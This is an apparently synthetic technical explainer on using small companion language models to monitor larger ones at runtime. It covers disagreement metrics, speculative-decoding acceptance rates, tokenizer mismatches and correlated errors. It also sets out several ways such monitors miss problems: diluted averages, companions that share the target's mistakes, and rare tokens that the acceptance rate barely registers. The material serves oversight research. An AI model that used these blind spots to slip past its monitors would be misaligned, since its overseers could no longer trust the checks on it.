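# Small companion models as runtime disagreement monitors for larger language models

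## How can a small model watch a larger one?

A runtime disagreement monitor runs a second language model beside the first and scores how far their predictions differ. The monitored model, usually the larger of the two, is the *target model*, and the other is the *companion model*. The score rises when the companion gives a low probability to something the target wrote. An operator can then send the answer to a person, put the question to a better model, or hold back an action before it runs. The appeal is mostly the low cost, since a companion with a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) adds little to the cost of running a target a hundred times its size.

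Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, illustrate the idea with a question about the year the United States entered the Second World War. Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters, answers "1942", but the correct year is 1941. This is a *confident error*, a wrong answer to which the model that gave it assigns high probability. A check of Llama's own uncertainty would therefore not flag it. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, then reads the question and answer together and assigns "1942" a low probability, which serves as the warning.

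The example presents the method a little too favorably. Qwen2.5-7B is about as large as Llama-3-8B and more accurate on three of the paper's four tests. On the fourth, which uses trivia questions without a supporting passage, like the one in the example, Llama scores 67% and Qwen 59%. The paper reports no result on that test for Qwen as Llama's companion. Every companion tested in the paper was at least as accurate as its target.

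### Probabilities, entropy and surprise

Language models process text as *tokens*, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. To produce a token, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one, called the *next-token distribution*, and the software draws the next token from it (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). Below, p is the target's distribution and q is the companion's.

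*Entropy* measures how spread out a model's next-token distribution p is: H(p) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary. A model that puts 97% on one token and 1% on each of three others has an entropy of about 0.24 bits. If it spreads its probability evenly over the four, the entropy is 2 bits. Low entropy means the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, whether or not that token is right.

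*Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts the tokens that actually appear in a text. A model's surprise at a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over the text. A perplexity of 4 means that the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a draw from four equally likely tokens. If the answer is the single token "1942", a companion that gives it a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2 on the answer, and one that gives it 1% has a perplexity of 100. *Cross-model perplexity* is one model's perplexity on text that another model wrote. *Cross-model entropy* is the companion's average entropy at the same positions, and the entropy at each position does not depend on which token the target chose there.

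These numbers are quick to compute because a model can process an existing text faster than it can generate one. Generating text takes a full pass through the network for each token, since every token depends on the ones before it. An existing text can go through in a single pass, called *prefill*, which yields q at every position.

A second model may help because the target model's own uncertainty signals, such as its entropy, can be poor at identifying wrong answers. Researchers usually measure such signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, on 456 synthetic questions about the meaning of words. Disagreement among ten repeated answers, the entropy of those answers and the model's stated confidence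 each separated wrong from right with an AUROC of about 0.62. On questions that gave common words a new meaning, the AUROC for stated confidence fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that Apple ships on its devices and found that it claimed about 99% confidence on average, with an AUROC near 0.52, though comparing five repeated answers did work. Repetition presumably helps only when a model's mistakes vary from one try to the next.

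A target model's own uncertainty has some value, and it beat the companion on some of Gorbett and Jana's trivia tests. But it is weakest at detecting confident errors, which a companion is meant to catch.

### Two arrangements

In the simpler arrangement, the target finishes an answer, or one step of a longer task, and the companion scores the text in one pass. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) uses Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to score the work of two coding agents (models that write and run commands in a loop). One agent ran on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, and the other on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed Anthropic model that exposes no probabilities. Each scoring pass takes about a tenth of a second on one graphics processor. A simple statistical model, fitted to logged successes and failures, then uses the companion's probabilities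 to predict whether the next command will fail.

The forecast reached an AUROC of 0.61 on Qwen3-Coder's work with the companion as Alibaba released it, and 0.77 after the researchers trained the companion on that agent's output. A small model used off the shelf may therefore forecast poorly without such training.

AUROC also doesn't show how often an alarm will be right in use. Once an operator picks a threshold, that depends on the *false-positive rate*, the share of good cases that set off an alarm, and on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are bad. At the threshold Grotov and Malykh chose, their gate caught 72% of failing commands at a false-veto rate of 14%, on tasks where 21% of commands failed. If the false-veto rate is the share of good commands blocked, then in a thousand such commands the gate stops 151 of the 210 bad ones and 111 of the 790 good ones, so 58% of its alarms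 are right. If only 1% of commands were bad, which is closer to the situation with rare and serious misbehaviour, the same gate would catch seven of the ten bad commands and block about 139 good ones, so roughly one alarm in twenty would be right.

In the other arrangement, the companion is already running for a different purpose. *Speculative decoding* speeds up generation by having a small *draft model* propose several tokens, which the target checks in one pass. The target keeps those that pass a test against its own distribution, and the share it keeps is the *acceptance rate*. As *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) explains, the final text follows the target's distribution exactly, however poor the draft model is. A poor draft model only makes generation slower. Each rejection is a small disagreement between p and q that the system computes anyway, so logging it takes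 almost no extra compute.

A companion model that reads finished text scores the words the user receives, whereas a rejected token in speculative decoding is a draft model's proposal that the user never sees. Engineers also have an incentive to reduce these rejections, which works against using them for monitoring. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) argues that developers should judge a draft model more by how much of its output the target model accepts than by its skill as a language model. A draft model trained on that principle is trained to disagree with the target as little as possible.

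### What the monitor must be able to see

*Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) sorts error detectors by their access to the model. White-box methods use the model's internal signals, gray-box methods use the token probabilities that some services return, and black-box methods use only the text. The reading companion can work as a black-box method because cross-model perplexity and entropy come from q alone. A *token probability ratio* divides the target's probability for a token by the companion's, so it needs one number per token from the target. Measures that compare all of p with all of q need the target's full distribution, as does exact speculative decoding.

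Outsiders rarely get that much access. OpenRouter is a gateway to more than 500 models, and Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach there return token probabilities, and only for the top 5 to 20 tokens. According to *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, Google's and OpenAI's services return usable probabilities, but Anthropic's public interface for Claude returns none. A company that runs its own target model has no such limits. In practice, only whoever serves the model can use the draft-model arrangement, while customers and outside auditors have to work with finished text.

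Comparing p with q token by token also requires that both models cut text into the same tokens. *TokenTiming* (Xiao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Scaling", which may be one token for the target and two, "Scal" and "ing", for the draft. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B share their whole vocabulary, but Vicuna-68M, a tiny model from another family, and Qwen3-32B share only about 5% of their combined vocabulary. The engine in *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) requires a shared tokenizer and checks for one before it runs. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (2025) instead translates tokens between the two vocabularies and looks for exact matches in the text, while *TokenTiming* re-cuts the draft's text with the target's tokenizer and aligns the two sequences. A reading companion avoids the problem by cutting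 the finished text with its own tokenizer. However, per-token averages from models with different tokenizers are not in quite the same unit, and *LLMbench* warns that token-level comparisons across models mix real differences with such tokenizer artefacts.

### Three kinds of companion

If the companion shares the target's mistake, it will also give that mistake a high probability, and the disagreement score will stay low. The companion's independence from the target therefore matters as much as its quality.

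An *independently trained* small model is the most separate kind, but it can still share errors with the larger model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even across developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same link between ability and similarity after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. A small companion therefore probably shares fewer mistakes with a strong target than another strong model would, but it makes more of its own.

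A *distilled* companion is trained on the target's output. Grotov and Malykh trained one companion to reproduce Qwen3-Coder's text and another to match its full distributions, and the two did almost equally well. Training helped because it brought q closer to p on ordinary work, leaving less routine disagreement to obscure the informative kind. Some of the gain came from learning the subject rather than the particular target: a companion trained on Qwen3-Coder reached 0.69 on Claude, compared with 0.60 without training and 0.76 with training on Claude's own text. Distillation probably also makes the companion less independent, since a companion that imitates the target closely enough will imitate its errors too. The paper does not measure how much this happened.

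The least independent kind is a *prediction head*, a small network attached to the target itself. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) lists a 500-million-parameter head for a 31-billion-parameter model. According to *Efficient and Robust Drafting with Multi-Token Prediction* (Galgani, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the head uses the target's final internal activations and its stored record of the context, whereas a standalone draft model sees only the text. This improves the head's guesses but makes it a less independent check, because if the target has misread the question, the head starts from the same misreading. Such heads are now common. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) lists Qwen3.5, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Preview among the models that ship with a head trained jointly with the target, and notes that developers add heads to other models afterwards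 by training them to imitate a frozen target.

### Using probabilities without asking for a verdict

Many safety systems already put a small model next to a large one, but they ask it something. A guard model such as Llama Guard reads a conversation and classifies it as safe or unsafe, and a "judge" model gets a prompt asking whether an answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues do something similar with a prediction head: they train a short artificial prompt and a small classifier on top of it, and the head then sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. All of these return a verdict. In a disagreement monitor nobody puts a question to the companion, which only predicts text, and the monitor uses nothing but its probabilities. (Grotov and Malykh sit near the border, since their forecast comes from a statistical model fitted to labelled outcomes, but the companion itself still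 only predicts.)

Gorbett and Jana used the same companions in two ways. They asked the companion whether the target's answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes", and they also measured the cross-model perplexity of the answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, asking the question gave an AUROC of 0.518 and perplexity gave 0.749. On grade-school mathematics the two were almost level, at 0.603 and 0.623. These averages cover pairs in which the companion was more accurate than the target by over five percentage points, so they don't show whether a weaker companion's probabilities would also beat its verdicts. A bare probability also comes with no reasons, whereas a judge model can at least name the step it objects to.

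That makes a high score hard to interpret. On the war question, a high score could have several causes. The target may have written "1942" and been wrong. It may have correctly written "1941" while the companion, a weaker model, put most of its probability on 1939, the year the war began in Europe. Or it may have written "In December 1941" while the companion put most of its probability on the year alone, so that both were right in different words. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that their score can penalise phrasing in this way.

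A gap in ability can cause a lot of disagreement by itself. When Galgani and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model to translate questions into database queries but left its prediction head unchanged, the model's next-token accuracy rose from 68% to 99%, while the acceptance rate for the head's predictions fell from 22% to 9%. Disagreement rose because the target had improved. A companion much smaller than its target is always in a similar position to that outdated head, so its score is useful for oversight only to the extent that the target's errors can be distinguished from everything else the companion fails to predict.

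## How is disagreement between two models measured?

Several measures reduce the target's next-token distribution p and the companion's q to one number, and they can rank the same two cases in opposite order. Natural logarithms give results in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

### Comparing complete distributions

For example, with a vocabulary of four tokens, the target might assign probabilities p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05) and the companion q = (0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10). The target puts most of its probability on the first token, while the companion rates the first and second as equally likely.

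*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences, TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|. The differences here are 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, so the distance is 0.30. In speculative decoding, the distance is also the probability that the target rejects a token the companion proposes, as Liu, Huang and colleagues explain in *Not-a-Bandit* (2025). It ranges from 0 to 1. Because it depends only on absolute differences, a token with low probability under both models hardly affects it, even if one probability is a hundred times the other.

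*KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* is an average log-ratio, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)]. The first token has a ratio of 1.75 and contributes 0.70 × 0.560 = 0.392. The other three each have a ratio of one half and together contribute 0.30 × (−0.693) = −0.208. The total is 0.184 nats. Swapping the two models gives KL(q‖p) = 0.192 nats.

The two directions give similar values here, but they can differ widely. Suppose that, for the first word of a reply, the target puts 99.9% on "Sure" and 0.1% on "Sorry", while the companion puts 40% on "Sure" and 60% on "Sorry". KL(p‖q) is then 0.91 and KL(q‖p) is 3.47. KL(p‖q) is large when the target gives substantial probability to tokens to which the companion gives almost none. KL(q‖p) is large in the reverse case, so it suits a monitor that looks for things the target should have written and didn't. Either divergence is infinite if its second distribution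 gives zero probability to a token to which its first gives a nonzero probability.

Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), connects the two measures. In the four-token example, it gives an upper bound of √(0.184/2) ≈ 0.303, just above the actual distance of 0.30. Taking KL in the other direction gives a bound of 0.310. A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance, but KL can be large even when the total variation distance is small.

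*Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids the infinities. *AdaSD* (2025) defines it as the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m), where m = ½(p + q). It stays finite because m always contains half of p, so p can never be more than twice m at any token. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds 1 bit. In the example it is 0.046 nats, or 0.067 bits. The cap on the ratio of p to m also makes it a poor choice for finding extreme ratios.

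Jensen-Shannon divergence also extends to several companions. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, prove that the average KL divergence from a set of companions to the target equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence among the companions plus the KL divergence from their averaged distribution to the target. An operator could therefore distinguish questions on which the companions disagree with one another from questions on which they agree but the target differs. The experiments used an eight-billion-parameter Llama target and three-billion-parameter companions trained for the purpose on separate portions of data. Off-the-shelf small models may separate the two cases less cleanly.

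### Scoring the token that appeared

The *token probability ratio*, p(w)/q(w) for the emitted token w, can be very large even when every measure above is small. Suppose the target's distribution is p = (0.68, 0.20, 0.10, 0.02) and the companion's is q = (0.69, 0.20, 0.1099, 0.0001). The two models give nearly the same probabilities to the first three tokens, and their total variation distance is 0.02. But if the fourth token appears, its ratio is 0.02/0.0001 = 200.

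| Measure | What it needs | Broad gap (first example) | Rare-token gap (second example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | all of p and q | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| KL(p‖q), nats | all of p and q | 0.184 | 0.087 |
| KL(q‖p), nats | all of p and q | 0.192 | 0.020 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, nats | all of p and q | 0.046 | 0.007 |
| Ratio p/q if the fourth token appears | one probability from each model | 0.5 | 200 |
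| Companion's surprise if the fourth token appears, nats | one probability from the companion | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| Companion's entropy, nats | all of q | 1.19 | 0.82 |

All four whole-distribution measures are higher for the broad gap than for the rare-token gap, and only KL(p‖q) gives the rare-token gap much weight. A monitor that raised an alarm at a KL divergence of 0.1 would flag the harmless-looking split between two common tokens and miss the rare-token gap. In the rare-token case, the ratio stays close to 1 the 49 times out of 50 that the target writes a different token, so it gives no advance warning that the target might write something the companion nearly rules out. That is probably acceptable for a monitor that checks finished text before anyone acts on it, since the harm comes from what the target actually wrote.

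If the target draws its tokens from p, the expected logarithm of the ratio is KL(p‖q), by definition. An operator can therefore estimate the divergence from finished text using only the probability each model gave each token, but the estimate is noisy. In the broad-gap example, the log-ratio is +0.56 seven times in ten and −0.69 three times in ten. It is negative when the companion gave the token a higher probability than the target did. The standard deviation is about three times the mean, so it would take about forty independent tokens of this kind for the average to be two standard errors above zero.

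With complete distributions, an operator can compute the exact KL at each position and add up the results. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proves that this sum gives the same answer on average as the log-ratio estimate, never goes negative and is never noisier. The paper compares the two methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, before and after fine-tuning to write favourable film reviews. Both gave a divergence of 6.76. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the log-ratio and 0.11 for the exact sum. The gain is modest, so an operator who can get only one probability per token loses only a little precision.

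### Scores from the companion alone

If the target exposes no probabilities, cross-model perplexity is the natural choice. For an answer of T tokens it is exp(−(1/T) Σ log q(wₜ)). A high value may look like disagreement, but it has a second ingredient. The expected surprise of the companion at a token drawn from p is the *cross-entropy* of p and q:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(v) log q(v)
= −Σ p(v) log p(v) + Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)]
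= H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The companion's surprise, measured as cross-entropy, is the target's entropy plus the divergence between the two models. In the broad-gap example, the cross-entropy is 1.055 nats, with 0.871 from the target's entropy and 0.184 from divergence. The corresponding perplexity is 2.87, the product of a factor of 2.39 from the target's entropy and 1.20 from divergence. The factor of 2.39 would remain even if the companion were a perfect copy of the target.

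The difference between KL divergence and cross-model perplexity matters most on open-ended text. Suppose a user asks for a cat's name, and both models spread their probability evenly over the same thousand names. They agree perfectly, so the KL divergence is zero, but the cross-model perplexity of any name is 1,000. If the target gets a sum wrong and the companion gives the wrong number a probability of 5%, the perplexity of that number is 20, fifty times lower than that of the cat's name.

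*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that a model's average surprise at text it has sampled itself converges to its average entropy along that text as the text gets longer. In experiments with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, this held even where very long outputs had become repetitive and ungrammatical. Over a long text, a companion identical to the target would therefore measure only how varied the target's choices were.

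Subtracting the companion's own entropy from its surprise is a correction that still needs only q. Mudireddy and colleagues found that Llama's average surprise was several standard deviations above its entropy on a magazine article and on a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro, as expected for text from another source. But this difference is not a true divergence, because it can be negative. In the broad-gap example it is 1.055 − 1.194 = −0.139, although the models plainly differ. That happens when q is flatter than p, and a companion much weaker than its target will probably have the flatter distribution much of the time. Familiar text also distorts the score. Llama's average entropy on an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* was 0.11 bits, which the researchers attribute to memorization.

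*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) describes a difficulty in using perplexity to detect machine-written text, which it calls the capybara problem. A paragraph about a capybara who is an astrophysicist has high perplexity under any model that isn't given the prompt, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The paper's detector therefore divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by the cross-entropy between that model's predictions and a second model's at the same positions, which adjusts for how unpredictable the passage is. The capybara paragraph, written by GPT-4, had unusually high perplexity, but its ratio was 0.73, below the cut-off of 0.901, so the detector correctly labelled it machine-written. The method requires the two models to share a tokenizer, and it worked best when they were very close in performance. The default pair is a seven-billion-parameter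 Falcon model and its instruction-tuned version, whereas a companion model is much smaller than its target.

Strictly speaking, cross-model entropy measures the companion's uncertainty, not its disagreement with the target. For a single-token answer, it depends only on the question, so it is the same whether or not the target answered correctly. For longer answers, the target's words affect it only as context for later positions. It can still indicate where the models are likely to differ. *R2R* (2025), a study of how to divide generation between a small and a large model, examined 7.6 million tokens and found that the small model's entropy was 3.8 times as high, on average, where the two diverged. The models were also more likely to diverge on rare tokens. High cross-model entropy is therefore mostly a sign that the passage is hard for the companion.

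### Why the target's own probabilities are not enough

An operator who samples tokens from the target's distribution p can't replace the companion by looking for stretches in which those tokens were less likely than p implied. The natural statistic for this is log p(w) + H(p), the log-probability of each token w corrected for the uncertainty at that position. When w is drawn from p, the average of log p(w) is Σ p(v) log p(v), which is −H(p) by definition. The statistic therefore averages zero at every position, whatever p is and whether or not the text makes sense.

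According to *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026), such a monitor fails because a model that repeats itself confidently gives each token a probability near 1, so both log p(w) and H(p) are near zero and the statistic hardly moves. On artificial token streams built to imitate different failures, an alarm based on the statistic went off for 63% of the healthy streams and only 42% of the confident loops. The statistic can only check that the software sampled from p.

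Replacing H(p) with −log q(w) gives the log-ratio log p(w) − log q(w), which averages to KL(p‖q) and is zero on average only if the models agree. The companion supplies a reference from outside the target model. It may still miss the repetition, because the log-ratio can reveal a fault only where the companion would have continued differently. A companion that reads the same sentence five times will probably give a high probability to a sixth, and then p and q are both near 1, so the log-ratio is near zero.

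### From tokens to an answer

An alarm about a whole answer requires combining hundreds or thousands of token scores into one number, usually their mean. The mean works for a short answer but dilutes a single bad token in a long one. A ratio of 200 has a logarithm of 5.3, so it raises the mean log-ratio of a 400-token answer by 0.013 nats. Later tokens can make the dilution worse, because once the target has written a wrong date, the companion also has that date in its context and may assign high probability to a fluent explanation of it.

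Disagreement tends to be concentrated in a minority of tokens. *LightReasoner* (2025) measured KL(p‖q) during mathematical reasoning, with p from a stronger model and q from a weaker one. The divergence was below 0.1 at 60% of tokens and above 0.4 at 20%. It averaged 1.99 where the two models preferred different tokens and 0.166 where they preferred the same one. A tenth of the tokens where they had the same first choice still had a divergence above 0.4, so counting only different first choices would miss some of the disagreement.

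Taking the maximum disagreement across tokens keeps a few high scores from being averaged away, but it makes false alarms more likely in longer answers. If a harmless token triggers the alarm at one in a thousand positions, and positions are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33% for a 400-token answer and 98% for a 4,000-token answer.

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) averages the hundred highest disagreement scores in each answer. The score is the cross-entropy H(p, q) between the monitored model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and a much stronger companion, a reasoning model with eight billion parameters. It predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.773 on the MATH500 problem set and 0.851 on grade-school mathematics. The small model's own entropy, averaged in the same way, reached 0.718 and 0.817. Since cross-entropy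 is entropy plus KL divergence, the differences of about 0.055 and 0.034 are a rough guide to what the companion added. The paper also finds that positions of high disagreement largely coincide with positions of high entropy, but some of that overlap arises because the disagreement score includes entropy.

A *sliding window* shows where in an answer a problem occurs. In a follow-up on compressed reasoning models, *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) average their signals over windows of 64 tokens, starting a new window every 32. Their signals all come from the model itself, but the same windows would work just as well with a companion model. A single log-ratio of 5.3 adds 0.083 to the mean of a 64-token window, six times what it adds over 400 tokens. They also compare each window with healthy windows from the same part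 of an answer. This comparison would also be useful in a disagreement monitor, because Shen and colleagues found that the largest disagreements cluster about 5% of the way into an answer and fall close to the background level by 20%. With one threshold for the whole answer, most alarms would probably come from near the start.

An operator can learn little from a token's identity about how much two models diverge on it, so leaving out tokens that carry little meaning, though convenient, could discard points of high divergence. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that "the" was among the most frequent tokens with high Jensen-Shannon divergence, although the great majority of its occurrences had low divergence. Its place in the argument probably mattered more than the word itself.

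### Temperature and truncation

Software rarely samples from a model's raw distribution. A *temperature* T sharpens or flattens it by making each probability proportional to p(v) raised to the power 1/T. If both models in the broad-gap example run at a temperature of 0.5, their total variation distance rises from 0.30 to 0.45 and KL(p‖q) rises from 0.184 to 0.455. At a temperature of 2, they fall to 0.15 and 0.048. A threshold chosen at one temperature therefore won't carry over to another.

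Using different temperatures for the two models is worse, because even identical models then appear to disagree. In the same example, a target that samples at temperature 0.5 and a companion that is an exact copy of it, scored at temperature 1, have a KL divergence of 0.15, nearly as much as the two different models have at equal temperature.

Some software also cuts off the tail of the distribution before sampling. Cutting the tail of q is dangerous for a monitor because a token that is only unlikely under the companion then gets a probability of zero and an infinite surprise. Gorbett and Jana used *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token. The averages derived above do not hold with greedy decoding. In the broad-gap example, the target would produce the first token every time, so the log-ratio would always be 0.56 instead of averaging 0.184. In the rare-token example,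 the fourth token would never appear.

### Different tokenizers

Total variation, both KL divergences, Jensen-Shannon divergence and the token probability ratio all require the two models to share a vocabulary. The acceptance test in speculative decoding does too, and *OmniDraft* (2025) adapts it by mapping the draft model's tokens to the target's vocabulary. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* includes a method that restricts the draft model's distribution to the tokens both models share. This is enough to speed up generation, but a monitor using it would discard the probability the companion gave to its other tokens and so miss any disagreement about them.

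Scores based on q alone can always be computed, but their per-token averages depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose the target generates "Scaling" as one token with a probability of 30%, a surprise of 1.20 nats. The companion's tokenizer splits the word into "Scal", to which the companion assigns a probability of 30%, and "ing", to which it assigns 99%. The companion's total surprise is almost the same as the target's, at 1.21 nats, but its average over the two tokens is only 0.61. Its perplexity is therefore 1.8, compared with 3.3 for the target.

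Comparing the models' total surprise over the same stretch of text removes that error. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) makes this comparison rigorous by treating each model as a distribution over strings of bytes, the units in which computers store text. Several token sequences can spell the same bytes, so the exact probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all those sequences. A single pass scores only one of them, so it slightly overstates the surprise.

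The usual shortcut is to divide total surprise by the number of bytes, which gives *bits per byte*. This unit depends on the tokenizer, although many researchers describe it as independent. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models, which spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. Which of these models scored better still depended on the tokenizer. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best, and two published tokenizers with vocabularies of about 200,000 tokens differed by 0.88 bits per byte. The paper also proves that no metric can have all three of these desirable properties: giving its best score only to the true distribution, scoring identical predictions identically, and rating all untrained models equally. Bits per byte has the first two and therefore lacks the third.

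Those are arguably the two to keep for a monitor, since nobody would deploy an untrained companion. But raw scores from different companions can't be compared directly, so each companion needs its own baseline from ordinary traffic. Ranking answers with one fixed companion avoids most of this problem. Even then, program code, or text in a language that the tokenizer splits into many short pieces, will have a different average score per token from English prose.

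### Same meaning, different words

All of these measures compare tokens, so they can register disagreement when two models mean the same thing but word it differently. Suppose a target begins a reply with "Yes" 90% of the time and "Correct" 10% of the time, while the companion has the proportions reversed. The total variation distance is 0.80 and the KL divergence is 1.76 nats, almost ten times that of the broad-gap example. If the two words are counted as one answer, both models give it 100% and the divergence is zero. The disagreement appears mainly at the token where the wordings differ, because once "Correct" is in its context, the companion can predict the rest of the sentence as well as it would have after "Yes".

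Differences in style also produce much of the disagreement between models. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) compared large reasoning models with small models from the same family and found that most of the tokens on which their first choices frequently differed were words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively".

Gorbett and Jana report that cross-model entropy is less sensitive to paraphrase than cross-model perplexity, but because it does not depend on which word the target chose, it also misses wrong words. To reduce sensitivity to paraphrase, the blog post *KL-Threshold Routing Between LLMs* suggests grouping tokens such as "king", "ruler" and "monarch" under one concept and computing the divergence over concepts instead of tokens. This grouping can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. The result depends on the quality of the grouping, and a careless one could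 merge two drug names that a doctor must keep apart.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement in the meaning of whole answers rather than in tokens. Several models each write answers to the same question, and the score compares how similar in meaning the answers are between models with how similar they are within one model. Across ten tasks with long answers, the score identified confident errors that repeated sampling from a single model had missed. The method needs more compute than a companion that only reads, because every model has to generate text. The five models tested all had between seven and nine billion parameters, so the experiments did not include a small model checking a much larger one.

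## What does the acceptance rate in speculative decoding show?

The acceptance rate, a by-product of speculative decoding, gives an estimate of total variation distance, but the estimate has its own distortions. In speculative decoding, the large model also checks the small one, which is the reverse of monitoring.

### One round of drafting and checking

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) describes a procedure that works in rounds. A round with k drafted tokens goes as follows.

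1. The draft model generates k tokens one after another, drawing each from its own distribution q.
2. The target reads all k tokens in a single pass, which yields its distribution p at each of those positions and at the position after the last one.
3. Going from left to right, the software accepts each drafted token w with probability min(1, p(w)/q(w)). A token to which the target gives at least as much probability as the draft model did always passes.
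4. At the first rejection, the software discards that token and everything drafted after it. It then draws a replacement from the leftover distribution, which is proportional to max(0, p(v) − q(v)).
5. If all k tokens pass, the software draws one extra token from p at the last position.

Speculative decoding discards the tokens after a rejection because the target computed their probabilities with the rejected token in the context. Every round still produces at least one token, so even with a useless draft model, the target needs no more passes than in ordinary decoding. In one of Leviathan and colleagues' examples, a target with 97 million parameters and a draft model with 6 million generated a 38-token sentence in nine target passes.

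In the earlier broad-gap example, p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05) and q = (0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10). If the draft model proposes the first token, the ratio p/q is 1.75 and the token always passes. Each of the other three tokens has a ratio of 0.5 and passes half the time. Every replacement is the first token, because it is the only one with more probability under p than under q.

### Why the companion has no influence on the text

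A token v can enter the text in two ways. In the first, the draft model proposes v and the test accepts it, which happens with probability q(v) × min(1, p(v)/q(v)) = min(p(v), q(v)). In the second, the test rejects a different token and the software draws v as the replacement. Let β be the probability that a proposal is accepted, which is the sum of min(p(v), q(v)) over the vocabulary. A rejection then has probability 1 − β, and the leftover distribution gives v a probability of [p(v) − min(p(v), q(v))]/(1 − β). Multiplying these two probabilities gives p(v) − min(p(v), q(v)), and adding the min(p(v), q(v)) from the first way gives exactly p(v).

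In the example, the first token appears with probability 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 and the second with probability 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20, the same as when sampling from the target model alone. The proof holds for any q, even that of a draft model that picks tokens at random.

The acceptance rate therefore measures the distance between the models, and the acceptance test does not correct the target's errors. Suppose that, on the question about the Second World War, the target gives 90% to the wrong year, 1942, and 10% to the right year, 1941, while the draft model reverses these probabilities. The draft model proposes 1941 nine times in ten, but the test accepts it only once in nine, so the text gives the wrong year 90% of the time, as it would without a draft model. The acceptance rate at that position is 20%. It would also be 20% if the target were right and the draft model wrong, because min(p, q)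 stays the same when p and q are swapped.

The guarantee depends on drawing the replacement from the leftover distribution. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* notes that many systems draw it from p instead, which is only approximately correct. In the broad-gap example, the first token would then appear with probability 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.61 instead of 0.70, so the text would drift toward the draft model. The chance of acceptance is 70% under either rule, so the acceptance rate would not reveal the drift.

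### Acceptance as overlap

For any two numbers, the smaller equals half of their sum minus their absolute difference: min(a, b) = ½(a + b − |a − b|). Adding this up over the vocabulary, where p and q each sum to one, gives

β = Σ min(p(v), q(v)) = 1 − ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)| = 1 − TV(p, q).

The average acceptance rate therefore estimates average overlap and, like total variation distance, is barely affected by rare tokens. In the rare-token example, the target gives a token 2% and the companion gives it 0.01%, yet the acceptance rate is 98%. The companion, as the draft model, almost never proposes that token, so when the token appears in the text, it is almost always as a replacement for a rejected one. The log then records one rejection, as it would for a harmless synonym, even though the target gives the token 200 times the probability that the companion does.

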